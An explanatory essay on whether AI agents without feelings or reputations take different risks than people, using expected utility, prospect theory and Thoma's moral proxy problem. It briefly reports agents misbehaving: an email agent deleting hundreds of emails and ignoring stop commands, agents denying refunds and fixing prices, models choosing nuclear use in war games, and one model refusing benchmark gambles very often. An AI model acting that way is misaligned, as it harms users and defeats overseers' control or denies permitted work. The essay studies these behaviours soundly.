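# Do AI agents without feelings or reputations take different risks than people?

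## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. A language model is a program that developers train first to predict text and then to answer and act. Companies already let agents book travel, approve purchases, run code and, in some brokerage accounts, trade shares. Nearly all this work involves risk, because the agent has to act before anyone can know the outcome. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring how people make such choices, and in the last few years researchers have begun asking language models the same questions. The answers matter to anyone who gives an agent a job that a person used to do, because the job's usual safeguards were designed for people.

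Suppose a company keeps its orders in a production database, the live one its business runs on, and someone has written a change that should make it faster. Nobody has tested the change on a copy. It will probably work and save a day, but if it goes wrong, it could delete customers' records. Mondaq's legal commentary *Governing AI That Acts, Series Introduction And Part 1* lists the deletion of a production database among the things that make an agent's mistake worse than a chatbot's.

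An employee making this decision might fear losing her job, or at least spending the weekend on repairs. She would be ashamed to explain to colleagues why she skipped the test. She may also remember the last outage, when a change that looked just as harmless took the site down. An agent with the same permissions has no job to lose and no colleagues to face, and the last outage can influence it only if somebody has left a record where the agent will read it. The question is whether the agent would run the change when the employee would have waited.

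### The argument from missing stakes

People who expect the agent to behave differently reason roughly as follows:

1. Fear, reputation and remembered losses restrain the risks that people take.
2. An AI agent has none of the three.
3. Nothing else in the agent does the work that they do in a person.
4. Therefore agents take different risks from people, and people cannot foresee which.

The argument depends on stakes, meaning what the chooser itself could gain or lose. Stakes here exclude the company's loss of records, which is the same whether a person or an AI agent runs the change.

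Sam Illingworth (2026) argues in *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do* that an AI agent has no preferences, no reputation and no fear of getting things wrong, and bears no consequences for failure. He draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other players choose. Its standard results assume that every player has something to lose. Prisoners fear punishment, and people who meet repeatedly protect their reputations. One of his examples is a negotiating agent that was told to buy an iPhone for $500 and agreed to pay $900. Another is an email agent that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, tried on a small inbox and then used on her real one. It began deleting more than 200 emails and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone.

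Other explanations fit both cases about as well as the argument does. An agent that had misread the price or lost track of an instruction would have done the same things. That would be a fault of risk perception, which is what a chooser believes about how likely and how bad the outcomes are. A fearful person who did not know she was in danger would press on too. Illingworth also claims more than he needs to when he says agents have no preferences. An agent without preferences, even in the minimal sense of reliably picking one option over another, would have no attitude to risk to compare with a person's.

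Scholars have made more careful versions of this claim. Illingworth reports that Martin Prause's paper "No Skin in the Game" concludes that missing stakes create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else carries the loss. The analogy is imperfect, because the insured driver in the textbook case also gains something from driving fast, whereas an agent without stakes has no share in the gains. The law professor Noam Kolt, whose work Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave* summarises, argues that the usual remedies for wayward human agents fail for AI because incentive schemes do not motivate an algorithm and nobody can sue or sanction the agent itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, gives the fullest statement of the psychological premise, as an objection to its own proposals. The objection is that penalties work on people because they frustrate desires,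 cause fear and inflict pain, and AI agents have no desires and feel neither fear nor pain.

Premise 3 matters most to the argument but gets the least defence. The reply in *How to Count AIs* is that agents are goal-oriented, meaning that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes, and an observer can predict their behaviour on that basis without supposing that they feel anything. An agent whose goal is to keep orders flowing has a reason, in this purely behavioural sense, to avoid a change that could stop them. Illingworth himself wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found 171 emotion-like patterns inside Claude that feel nothing but change its answers. Such patterns are functional emotions: they represent emotion concepts and affect behaviour as those emotions might, whether or not the model feels anything. If one of them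 affects behaviour as fear does, premise 3 is false even if no agent has ever felt fear.

Some evidence points the other way. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had current models play out crises between two fictional nuclear powers, and called the results sobering in *Shall we play a game?* (2026). According to Belshaw's account of the study in *It's so over*, the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games and showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" at the prospect of all-out war. Horror could well be what holds a human leader back. Still, the rate of nuclear use in a fictional crisis shows a difference from people only when compared with the rate for people who play the same crisis under the same rules.

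The first two premises are also weaker than they look. Self-interest leads people to take some bad risks and avoid others. Pai observes in *Don’t be naive, Agentic AI won’t eliminate agency costs* that algorithms do not negotiate bonuses or conceal incompetence. The employee at the database, by contrast, might run the untested change because she is afraid to tell her boss it will be late. Some agents may also come to have reputations. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets in which software agents collect ratings that bring in later business, which makes a good record worth protecting, at least where an agent cannot easily start again under a new identity.

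### The argument from training text

The opposing argument starts from where language models come from:

1. A language model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote.
2. People write constantly about risk: what they feared, what they regret, what they tell a colleague to check before touching a live database.
3. A program that predicts such text well has to pick up how people choose under risk, whether or not it feels anything.
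4. Therefore an agent built on that program takes roughly the risks that people take, and people can foresee them about as well as they foresee one another's.

The central idea comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which argues that models lack the biological mechanisms of feeling but learn from text "saturated with human reports of feelings about outcomes". On this view, the agent working on the database has never been through an outage itself, but it has learned from thousands of other people's accounts of outages and the advice they drew from them.

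Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School reached a similar view by watching agents work. He and Harper Jung gave 20 commercial models a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year, with $500 to start and an instruction to maximise profit. Some denied customers refunds and some fixed prices with competitors. When the simulation charged the agents for the text they generated while reasoning, they stopped weighing refund requests carefully and began dismissing them. In Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), Soltes says that agents under similar constraints "reproduce the same myopic and biased behaviors we associate with people". This comparison covers the kind of behaviour but not its frequency. Somebody replacing an employee with an agent needs to know how often people would do the same with the same $500.

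The weak point here is the step from what people write to how they choose. Marks and Vollberg note that positive emotion words outnumber negative ones across languages, although bad events usually affect people more than good ones. A model that learned what outcomes are worth from how people talk about them could pick up that positive skew. It would then have an attitude that came from human text but that hardly any human holds. Later training can also move a model away from what it learned from the text.

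### More risk, different risk, unpredictable risk

The first argument's conclusion bundles together claims that can come apart, and a good deal of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

"More risk" means that the agent runs the untested change more often than the employee would. The premises don't establish this, because removing a restraint leads to more risk only if something is already pushing the agent towards risk. "Different risk" also includes taking less risk than the employee, as when an agent refuses to touch the database even for a trivial, fully tested change. "Unpredictable risk" means that observers can't tell beforehand what the agent will do.

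An agent can differ greatly from people and still be predictable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested models of several generations on hypothetical gambles and found that the newest ones tend to be steadier and closer to risk neutral than their predecessors. They mostly pick whichever option pays more on average, and rewording the question hardly changes their choices. Few people choose like that, so imagining how uneasy a gamble would make you is a bad way to predict such a model's choice, and calculating the average payoffs is a good one. There were exceptions on the cautious side, notably Claude Opus 5.5, which refused very often. So even if every premise of the first argument is true, it supports at most the conclusion that human intuition is a poor guide to agents, which does not imply that measurement would be a poor guide too.

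### How a language model becomes an agent

Both arguments make claims about what goes into an agent, so the stages of its making matter.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of mostly human text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions. To get a base model to rate how a loss would feel, Marks and Vollberg had to write prompts that stopped mid-sentence, where a number would naturally come next.

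Developers then post-train the model using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and rewards for success at tasks. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it can also give the model new attitudes. Marks and Vollberg point out, for instance, that tuning a model towards responses people like favours agreeable, positive language. Comparing a base model with post-trained ones is therefore the cleanest way to tell which stage an attitude came from. Such comparisons can be hard to arrange. Marks and Vollberg tested one base model, but the provider withdrew it before their main round of data collection.

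Tools make the assistant an agent. Surrounding software lists the actions open to the model, such as querying a database or sending an email. The model writes a request for one of them, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model reads that text and writes its next request. This loop can run for hours. Permission matters as much as this machinery. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines agentic AIs as systems that can take complex actions with little supervision and are permitted to do so.

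A model's context is everything it has available to read at a given step: the instructions, the results so far and its own earlier messages. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, so a setback on Monday can affect a decision on Tuesday only through text that is in the context on Tuesday. Some agents keep notes for this reason. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood compares them to the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who relies on written reminders, and adds that they sometimes forget to write things down. Whether "agents have no remembered losses" is true therefore depends on the set-up. The same model with an incident log in its context has a record of losses, whether or not it uses that record.

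### Expected value, utility and the price of certainty

A single gamble can define the basic measures. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a fixed, guaranteed number of tokens (a play currency) and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing.

The expected value of the gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. The experimenters varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. With 5 on offer most choosers gamble, with 15 they take the sure thing, and somewhere between they switch. The sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble is the certainty equivalent. Subtract it from the expected value and the result is the risk premium. A person who is indifferent between the gamble and 7 sure tokens has a premium of 3, which is how much average payoff she gives up to be rid of the uncertainty.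 A positive premium means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality, and a negative one means risk seeking. (Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their risk-averse models have negative premiums.)

Why would anyone accept 7 instead of an average of 10? One answer is that the second ten tokens are worth less to her than the first ten. Economists express this with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, and they replace expected value with expected utility:

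EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

where each p is a probability and each u(x) the utility of an outcome. If utility is the square root of the number of tokens, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24. A sure 5 tokens has the same utility, so the certainty equivalent is 5 and the premium is 5.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think this leaves something out. They imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one and agree that the chance of getting a table at the fashionable one is about 50%. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the dull one. They have the same values and beliefs but different risk attitudes. A risk attitude is the way a chooser turns given beliefs about outcomes into a choice. We cannot tell from a certainty equivalent alone whether a chooser resembles Kate or simply has little use for more tokens,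 and Mikaelson and colleagues accept that their method does not distinguish the two.

People's choices also show a well-known pattern that no utility function can reproduce, which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe from the work of the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, most prefer the chance of $5 million. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. Evidently people give the step from certain to almost certain more weight than its one percentage point. This is an instance of probability weighting, which means treating a probability as larger or smaller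 than it is when choosing.

### Prospect theory and the human benchmark

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory to describe choices of this sort. Besides weighting probabilities, people in the theory judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually how things stand now, and not as final amounts of wealth. The value function for a change of x is commonly written:

- v(x) = x^α for gains
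- v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses

The exponent α sets the curvature. When α is below 1, each additional pound won or lost matters less than the one before. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight a loss carries compared with an equal gain, and λ = 1 means there is no loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg give the classic human estimates as about 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, and they cite a lower estimate for λ, about 1.96, from a recent meta-analysis.

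The effects of these numbers depend on the gamble. In the gamble over 20 tokens, α = 0.88 alone gives a certainty equivalent of about 9.1, just below the expected value, and λ has no effect because there is nothing to lose. In a coin toss that loses 10 on tails, leaving probability weighting aside, a chooser with λ = 2.25 needs a prize of about 25 on heads to accept. With λ = 1.96 the prize must be about 21.5, and with λ = 1 it need only be 10. A test that offers an agent only gains will therefore miss the part of human risk-taking in which people depart furthest from expected value.

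Curvature has the opposite effect for losses. The same formula makes a person prefer a 50% chance of losing 20 to a certain loss of 10, so someone who already feels behind can appear to seek risk. λ applies to possible future losses, while premise 1 concerns remembered ones, and a chooser could be sensitive to one kind without being sensitive to the other.

These terms make the claim about agents precise enough to test. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates encounters between people and AI agents, giving the people prospect-theory preferences and the agents plain expected-utility maximisation. This is a modelling assumption. As a description of real agents, it would imply three things that can each be measured: λ is 1, the reference point makes no difference, and a probability of 1% counts as 1%.

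Judging the agent at the database takes four steps. The first is to define the difference in risk-taking, since "it will be reckless" and "I can't tell what it will do" require different evidence. The second is to predict that difference from how fear, reputation and liability affect people, and from what training could substitute for them. The third is to measure it with gambles that include losses. The fourth is to check the measurements against what the agent does when it has real tools, because Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries are not guaranteed to carry over to its actions.

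## State which difference in risk is meant

Suppose the agent runs the untested change on the orders database, and the employee, given the same facts, would have waited. At least seven differences could explain this, and we need to distinguish them because each calls for a different remedy. For example, better information will help an agent that has misjudged the odds, but not one that knows the odds and accepts the risk.

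- Beliefs. The agent puts the chance of losing records at 1 in 10,000, and the employee puts it at 1 in 100.
- Utility curvature. They agree on the odds but value the outcomes differently. For the agent, losing 10,000 records is exactly ten times as bad as losing 1,000. For the employee it is far worse than that, because the company might not survive it.
- Probability weighting. They agree on the odds and on how bad each outcome is, but the employee gives a 1% chance of disaster more than 1% of the weight in her decision.
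- Loss aversion. The employee minds losing a day's work more than she values saving one, while the agent treats the two as equal and opposite.
- Personal stakes. The employee could lose her job or her colleagues' respect, and the agent could not.
- Options noticed. The employee thinks of making a backup first, which removes most of the danger. The agent only compares running the change with doing nothing.
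- Consistency. The agent ran the change this time, but it would have waited if someone had worded the request slightly differently.

Differences in belief are differences in risk perception, while utility curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion are all part of risk attitude in the broad sense. Personal stakes are part of neither, because they change the gamble itself. The employee and the agent deal with the same database but face different payoffs. The argument from missing stakes is about these payoffs, although people who make it often draw conclusions about risk attitude.

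Lottery experiments cannot reveal which options a chooser notices, because the experimenter lists every option. An agent could have an ordinary attitude to gambles described to it and still act recklessly because it never considered the backup. It could also find an option that a person would rule out at once. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose owner is very cautious about being late. To respect that caution, the car drives recklessly, at 30 mph over the speed limit, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of arriving on time.

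People's choices about risk are not always consistent either, and can change with the wording. In an experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described the outcomes as people saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but when they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. So an agent whose choices shift with the wording does not necessarily differ from people. To show a difference, researchers have to compare how far the agent's and people's choices shift and which wordings shift them.

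### Expected utility and risk-weighted expected utility

Curvature and probability weighting are easy to confuse, since either can make a chooser accept less than a gamble's average payoff. Writing expected utility in a slightly unusual way helps to keep them apart. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the higher one:

EU = u(low) + p × [u(high) − u(low)]

This equals the probability-weighted sum of the two utilities. The chooser is sure of at least the low outcome and has a chance p of the improvement from low to high. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak replaces p with a function of p, the risk function r, and calls the result risk-weighted expected utility:

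REU = u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)]

The function must give r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility again. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of the improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, so the chooser is risk averse even if every extra dollar is worth as much to her as the one before. A function that gives a 50% chance a weight above 0.5 makes her risk seeking.

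With more than two outcomes, the chooser ranks them from the worst, x₁, to the best and weights each step up by the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(x₃ or better)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

One of Buchak's examples is a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The chooser is sure of $1, with a ½ chance of at least $1 more and a ¼ chance of another $2. If utility equals dollars, the expected utility is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 2. Replacing each probability p with r(p) = p² lowers the value to 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2 = 1.375.

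Under p², the last step to certainty adds the most weight. Going from a 10% chance to an 11% chance adds 0.0021, while going from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, more than nine times as much. This is how the theory accommodates Allais's pattern. Suppose a chooser with r(p) = p² assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. The certain million is worth 1 to her and the gamble with the 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so she takes the certain million. But an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121 and a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02, so she takes the chance of $5 million.

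Buchak holds that the risk function, r, measures how far a chooser will give up the chance of something better to guarantee herself something decent, and that it is neither a belief nor a desire. A chooser who squares probabilities does not think that good outcomes are unlikely, and she may want money as much as anyone does. On this view, the curvature of her utility function isn't properly a risk attitude, because it describes how much the outcomes are worth to her.

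Buchak thinks it can be rational to choose this way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. This dispute matters less for comparing an agent with a person, since Buchak's formula can be used without resolving it. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) uses the formula only to describe and interpret real choosers, and leaves open whether they ought to choose that way.

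### Four choosers and one price

Take again the gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, which pays 10 on average. Here are four choosers who would each accept 5 sure tokens as exactly as good:

- Ana's utility is the square root of the number of tokens, which gives the certainty equivalent of 5 worked out earlier.
- Ben values every token equally but weights a probability p as p². For him the gamble is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5.
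- Cleo values every token equally and weights probabilities at face value, but she believes the chance of winning is 25%. For her, too, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5.
- Dan values every token equally and has the odds right, but if the gamble fails he suffers an embarrassment as bad as losing 10 tokens. For him it is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5.

Each of them has a risk premium of 5, so you can't tell them apart from that number alone, but changing the gamble separates some of them. Suppose the low outcome rises from 0 to 10, which raises the average payoff to 15. Ana's certainty equivalent is now about 14.6, because her utility curve is much flatter between 10 and 20 than it is near zero. Ben's is 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 12.5, and Cleo's is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5. Dan still feels embarrassed when he misses the 20, so his is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (10 − 10) = 10.

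Ben and Cleo still make the same choices however we change the two prizes, as long as the larger one depends on the same event. We can tell them apart by asking how likely they think that event is, since Ben answers 50% and Cleo 25%. An experimenter can do the same with a language model by asking separately for its probability estimate and its choice.

We can also separate belief from risk attitude without relying on what choosers say about themselves. Neth starts from a method that Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926, which treats the price somebody will pay for a bet as a measure of belief. Neth's example is a man who knows that a coin is fair but will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar on heads. Ramsey's method would lead us to conclude that he thinks heads has a 10% chance. The price depends on both belief and risk attitude, so one price can't reveal either. We can separate them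 by moving the prize to the other outcome, so that the 20 tokens depend on the coin landing tails instead of heads. Ben values the bet the same either way, whereas Cleo, who thinks tails has a 75% chance, now values it at 15.

The table adds one more change, in which nobody ever learns how the original gamble turned out. It lists each chooser's certainty equivalent, and no two rows are the same.

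| Chooser | 20 or 0 | 20 or 10 | 20 or 0, with the prize moved to tails | 20 or 0, with the result kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (utility √x) | 5 | 14.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben (weights p as p²) | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cleo (believes 25%) | 5 | 12.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Dan (embarrassment) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Neth extends the swap to other probabilities with lotteries. If a chooser does not mind which of 100 tickets carries the prize, she must think they all have the same chance. She therefore gives any 30 of them a 30% chance of including the winner, and the price she puts on those 30 reveals r(0.3). The method assumes we already know her utility function and that her preferences do not change while we ask. The second assumption is strong for a language model whose answers may change with the wording.

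Confusing these explanations leads to bad predictions as well as bad remedies. Suppose a tester sees an agent decline a coin toss that would lose $100 or win $110, and attributes this to the curvature of its utility function. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that, under expected utility theory, anyone who would decline that toss however rich they were must also decline a toss that could lose $1,000, no matter how large the prize. Declining at any given level of wealth implies that an extra dollar is worth at least 9% less once the chooser is $210 richer, and this compounds so fast that even an unlimited prize has a limited value. Hardly anybody is that cautious, so a utility curve fitted to small gambles can be a poor guide to large ones.

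Loss aversion can also produce the price of 5 if a chooser treats the sure tokens as already hers. With λ = 3 and 5 tokens in hand, she sees the gamble as either gaining 15 or losing 5, which balance because 15 = 3 × 5. When the low outcome is 10, her price is 12.5, the same as Ben's. Their prices differ for a 90% chance of 20, which Ben values at 16.2 and she values at 15.

### What removing the embarrassment changes

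Dan best fits the argument from missing stakes. Removing the embarrassment changes his payoffs in the original gamble from 20 and −10 to 20 and 0, which raises his certainty equivalent from 5 to 10. He now accepts gambles he used to refuse, but his risk attitude hasn't changed, because he still multiplies each payoff by its probability. He was already risk neutral about everything that mattered to him, although an observer who counted only tokens would have called him risk averse.

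An agent that feels no embarrassment could therefore take more risks than Dan while having the same attitude to risk. Removing embarrassment wouldn't change the risks Ben takes, because he feels none. How much more risk an agent takes than a given employee depends partly on why the employee was careful, which we can't learn by looking at the agent.

Removing a personal stake can also reduce risk-taking. Suppose Dan's colleagues mock anyone who plays safe, and the mockery is as bad for him as losing 10 tokens. He will choose the gamble unless the sure amount is at least 20 tokens. An agent that doesn't care about the mockery would take the sure amount once it reaches 10, so it would look more cautious than Dan.

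Distinguishing stakes from attitudes to risk changes what we expect people to do when circumstances change, though some would object that the difference is only one of description, since any attitude can be described as a stake. Perhaps Ben simply hates uncertainty, which would make his dislike a stake, like Dan's embarrassment. Clatterbuck and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that a risk-averse person may dislike the distress of taking a risk and a risk-seeking one may enjoy the thrill. Even so, secrecy doubles Dan's price without changing Ben's. An employer could also give an agent something like Dan's payoffs by building a penalty for failure into its goal, whereas making it choose as Ben does would take a different decision rule.

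### Compared with whom

A claim that an agent takes different risks also needs a point of comparison, which could be the user the agent acts for, the average person, a professional who does the same job, or a risk-neutral calculator.

Whether an agent counts as cautious or bold can depend on the comparison. An agent with a certainty equivalent of 8 for the gamble over 20 tokens would give up 2 tokens, or 20% of the average payoff, to avoid the uncertainty. That is cautious compared with a risk-neutral calculator. But Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people commonly give up between 20% and 50%, which puts the same agent at the bold end of the ordinary human range. It might still be more cautious than its own user.

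The average person is an imprecise benchmark because attitudes to risk vary between people and with the stakes. In a standard test by the economists Holt and Laury, people make ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. Across the versions of the test, between 56% and 81% of people were risk averse, 13% to 29% were risk neutral and 6% to 15% were risk seeking. An agent that matched the average would therefore take too much risk for some users and too little for others. When Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income, nearly all of them were at least somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the stakes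 rose. A fair comparison therefore gives the agent and the people the same stakes.

Professionals follow the norms of a role, which may differ from both their own attitudes to risk and their clients'. A doctor need not order every possible test for a very anxious patient or perform risky surgery on a daring one. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. Professionals seem the most useful comparison for the agent at the database, because the company wants to know whether the agent is as careful as a competent database engineer. The company can learn little about that from the average person's attitude to small lotteries.

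Risk neutrality is an exact standard, but it allows some strange choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe one bet that wins 10 or loses 1 on a fair coin flip, and another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser has no preference between them. The standard is also incomplete until someone specifies what the chooser is neutral about. An agent that is risk neutral about records lost can be far from risk neutral about the company's survival.

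### Representative or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues offer two models of the relationship between an agent and its user, and each calls for a different comparison of risk attitudes. In the proxy model, the agent represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. In the off-the-shelf tool model, the agent is a means to good results, so the developer sets its risk attitude or keeps it within narrow limits, and users choose among the tools.

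Much of the disagreement is about why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose you are cautious and learn that your financial adviser put your retirement savings on an extremely risky bet, which won. If you were cautious only as a way of getting money, you have lost nothing, and a tool that gets good results by other methods is good enough. If you object to the risk itself, the adviser acted against your values even though the bet won. That objection supports the proxy model, which also suits jobs such as sending emails in the user's name.

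The proxy model works badly for reckless users, because a car that copied its owner's taste for speed would endanger other people on the road. Even a reasonable user may have conflicting attitudes. Someone who is very cautious about both her investments and her retirement may pick the safest option for every investment, which can leave her with far less at retirement. People's answers about risk also vary so much between tests and situations that Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to start with a rough question, asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answer would match each user to a ready-made profile. An AI travel agent for extremely cautious people might get them to the airport six hours before an international flight, and one for extreme risk-takers an hour before.

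Tools can come with a track record, as investment funds do. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 grows between 1970 and 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The conservative portfolio's largest loss was 14% and the aggressive one's was 44%. A saver can choose between these without stating a utility function. But no menu fits everyone, so the developer has to decide whether to err toward caution or toward risk. Buchak has argued for caution when we don't know someone's attitude to risk. For example, a driver who finds that the seatbelts in her carpool are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to arrive late because she was fixing the belts.

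Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter. An overcautious financial agent deprives a bold client of likely gains, and the client has reason to complain. Treating that harm as automatically smaller than a loss already assumes risk aversion. They still conclude that the tool model has considerable practical and ethical strengths. The case for it looks strongest when an agent's failures harm people other than the user. When a decision affects only the user, such as how long to spend at an airport, it is harder to see why the developer's attitude to risk should count for more than the user's.

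### Thoma's moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf an artificial agent decides, a question that comes before the choice of its attitude to risk. It could stand in for a low-level agent, meaning the user or the kind of person who used to make the decision. Or it could stand in for a high-level agent, such as a developer or regulator, who settles many decisions at once by determining how the system behaves. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that, under risk, the two answers lead to different designs.

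In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, so a centre that is risk neutral about lives must take it. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and thinks they would be neither irrational nor immoral. A risk-neutral centre would have to gamble even if the chance of saving three people fell to 34%, because it would still save 1.02 people on average.

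Suppose a designer settles a hundred such decisions at once, with the same options each time and independent outcomes. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescue looks unreasonable from the designer's position. Thoma finds the same reversal with a self-driving car that must either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 independent repetitions, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

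Thoma concludes that an agent standing in for a designer should be risk neutral in each decision, while one standing in for an individual should at least be able to be risk averse. She accepts that both answers have drawbacks. Respecting individual caution will almost certainly produce worse results overall. Imposing neutrality means systems make choices people would reject on reflection, and it gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. The two perspectives recommend different designs, so somebody has to pick one even if users and developers share responsibility.

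The argument for neutrality is more convincing when the gains and losses fall on the same party. Thoma deliberately sets aside the question of how risks should be spread among people, but the database case makes it hard to avoid. The agent's vendor may find that running untested changes saves its customers more time in total than they lose, but the company whose records disappear doesn't benefit from the time other companies saved.

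On the other hand, an agent can put a single user in something like the designer's position. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse to take this bet once, but more would agree to take it a hundred times. The chance of losing money overall is 50% after one toss and about 7% after a hundred. Someone whose agent makes hundreds of small decisions a week therefore has a reason to be less cautious about each one than she was when she made them herself, and an agent that takes more risk than she used to may still be serving her well.

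### Many copies of one model

This arithmetic assumes that the bets are independent, as Thoma states for her own examples. Bets made by copies of the same model may not be independent, because the copies share the same weights. If one copy misreads an ambiguous warning from popular database software, the others may well misread it too.

Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each take a bet with a 99% chance of gaining 2 and a 1% chance of losing 100. Each bet gains 0.98 on average. If the bets are independent, the total averages 980 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 321, and the chance of any overall loss is around 0.3%. If all the bets succeed or fail together, the average is still 980, but there is a 99% chance of gaining 2,000 and a 1% chance of losing 100,000. With independent bets, the chance of losing that much is negligible.

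Expected value is the same in both cases, so a risk-neutral developer would be indifferent between them, but Ben, who squares probabilities, would not be. He values a single bet at −100 + 0.9801 × 102, which is just below zero, so he turns it down. A thousand independent bets are worth about 800 to him, so he accepts them. A thousand bets that fail together are worth about −30, so he rejects them. Repetition can make a cautious person willing to gamble, as Thoma's designer was, only to the extent that the failures are independent.

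Complete dependence is an extreme case. Copies work with different instructions and data, and their output usually involves some randomness, so many of their mistakes will be independent. But even a correlation of 0.01 between any two bets, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, raises the standard deviation of the total from 321 to about 1,060. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs as an example of what many fast, correlated systems can do. They also expect a few companies' models to make decisions that millions of different people used to make.

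A thousand copies of an agent could be more dangerous than a thousand engineers even if each copy had the average engineer's beliefs and risk attitude, because engineers would not all misread the same warning at once, as the copies could. A test of one agent against one person cannot detect this difference.

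## Predict the effect of missing fear from evidence on people

The argument from missing stakes assumes that fear, reputation and remembered losses restrain the risks people take. Neurologists can test the claim about fear because some strokes, tumours and infections damage the brain areas responsible for emotional reactions but leave intelligence largely intact. If fear restrains people, these patients should accept risks that others refuse. In some experiments they do, which loses them money in one well-known game and earns them money in another.

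### Somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio wanted to explain why some patients with damage to the front of the brain reasoned well but made terrible decisions. His answer, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that good decisions need help from the body ("somatic" means bodily). The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. Something bad happens and the person's body reacts. The database goes down, and her heart races and her palms sweat.
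2. Her brain stores the link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. Damasio gives this job to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain near the midline.
3. When she later considers something similar, the link brings the feeling back. Either her body reacts again, or her brain skips the body and only represents the reaction, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop.
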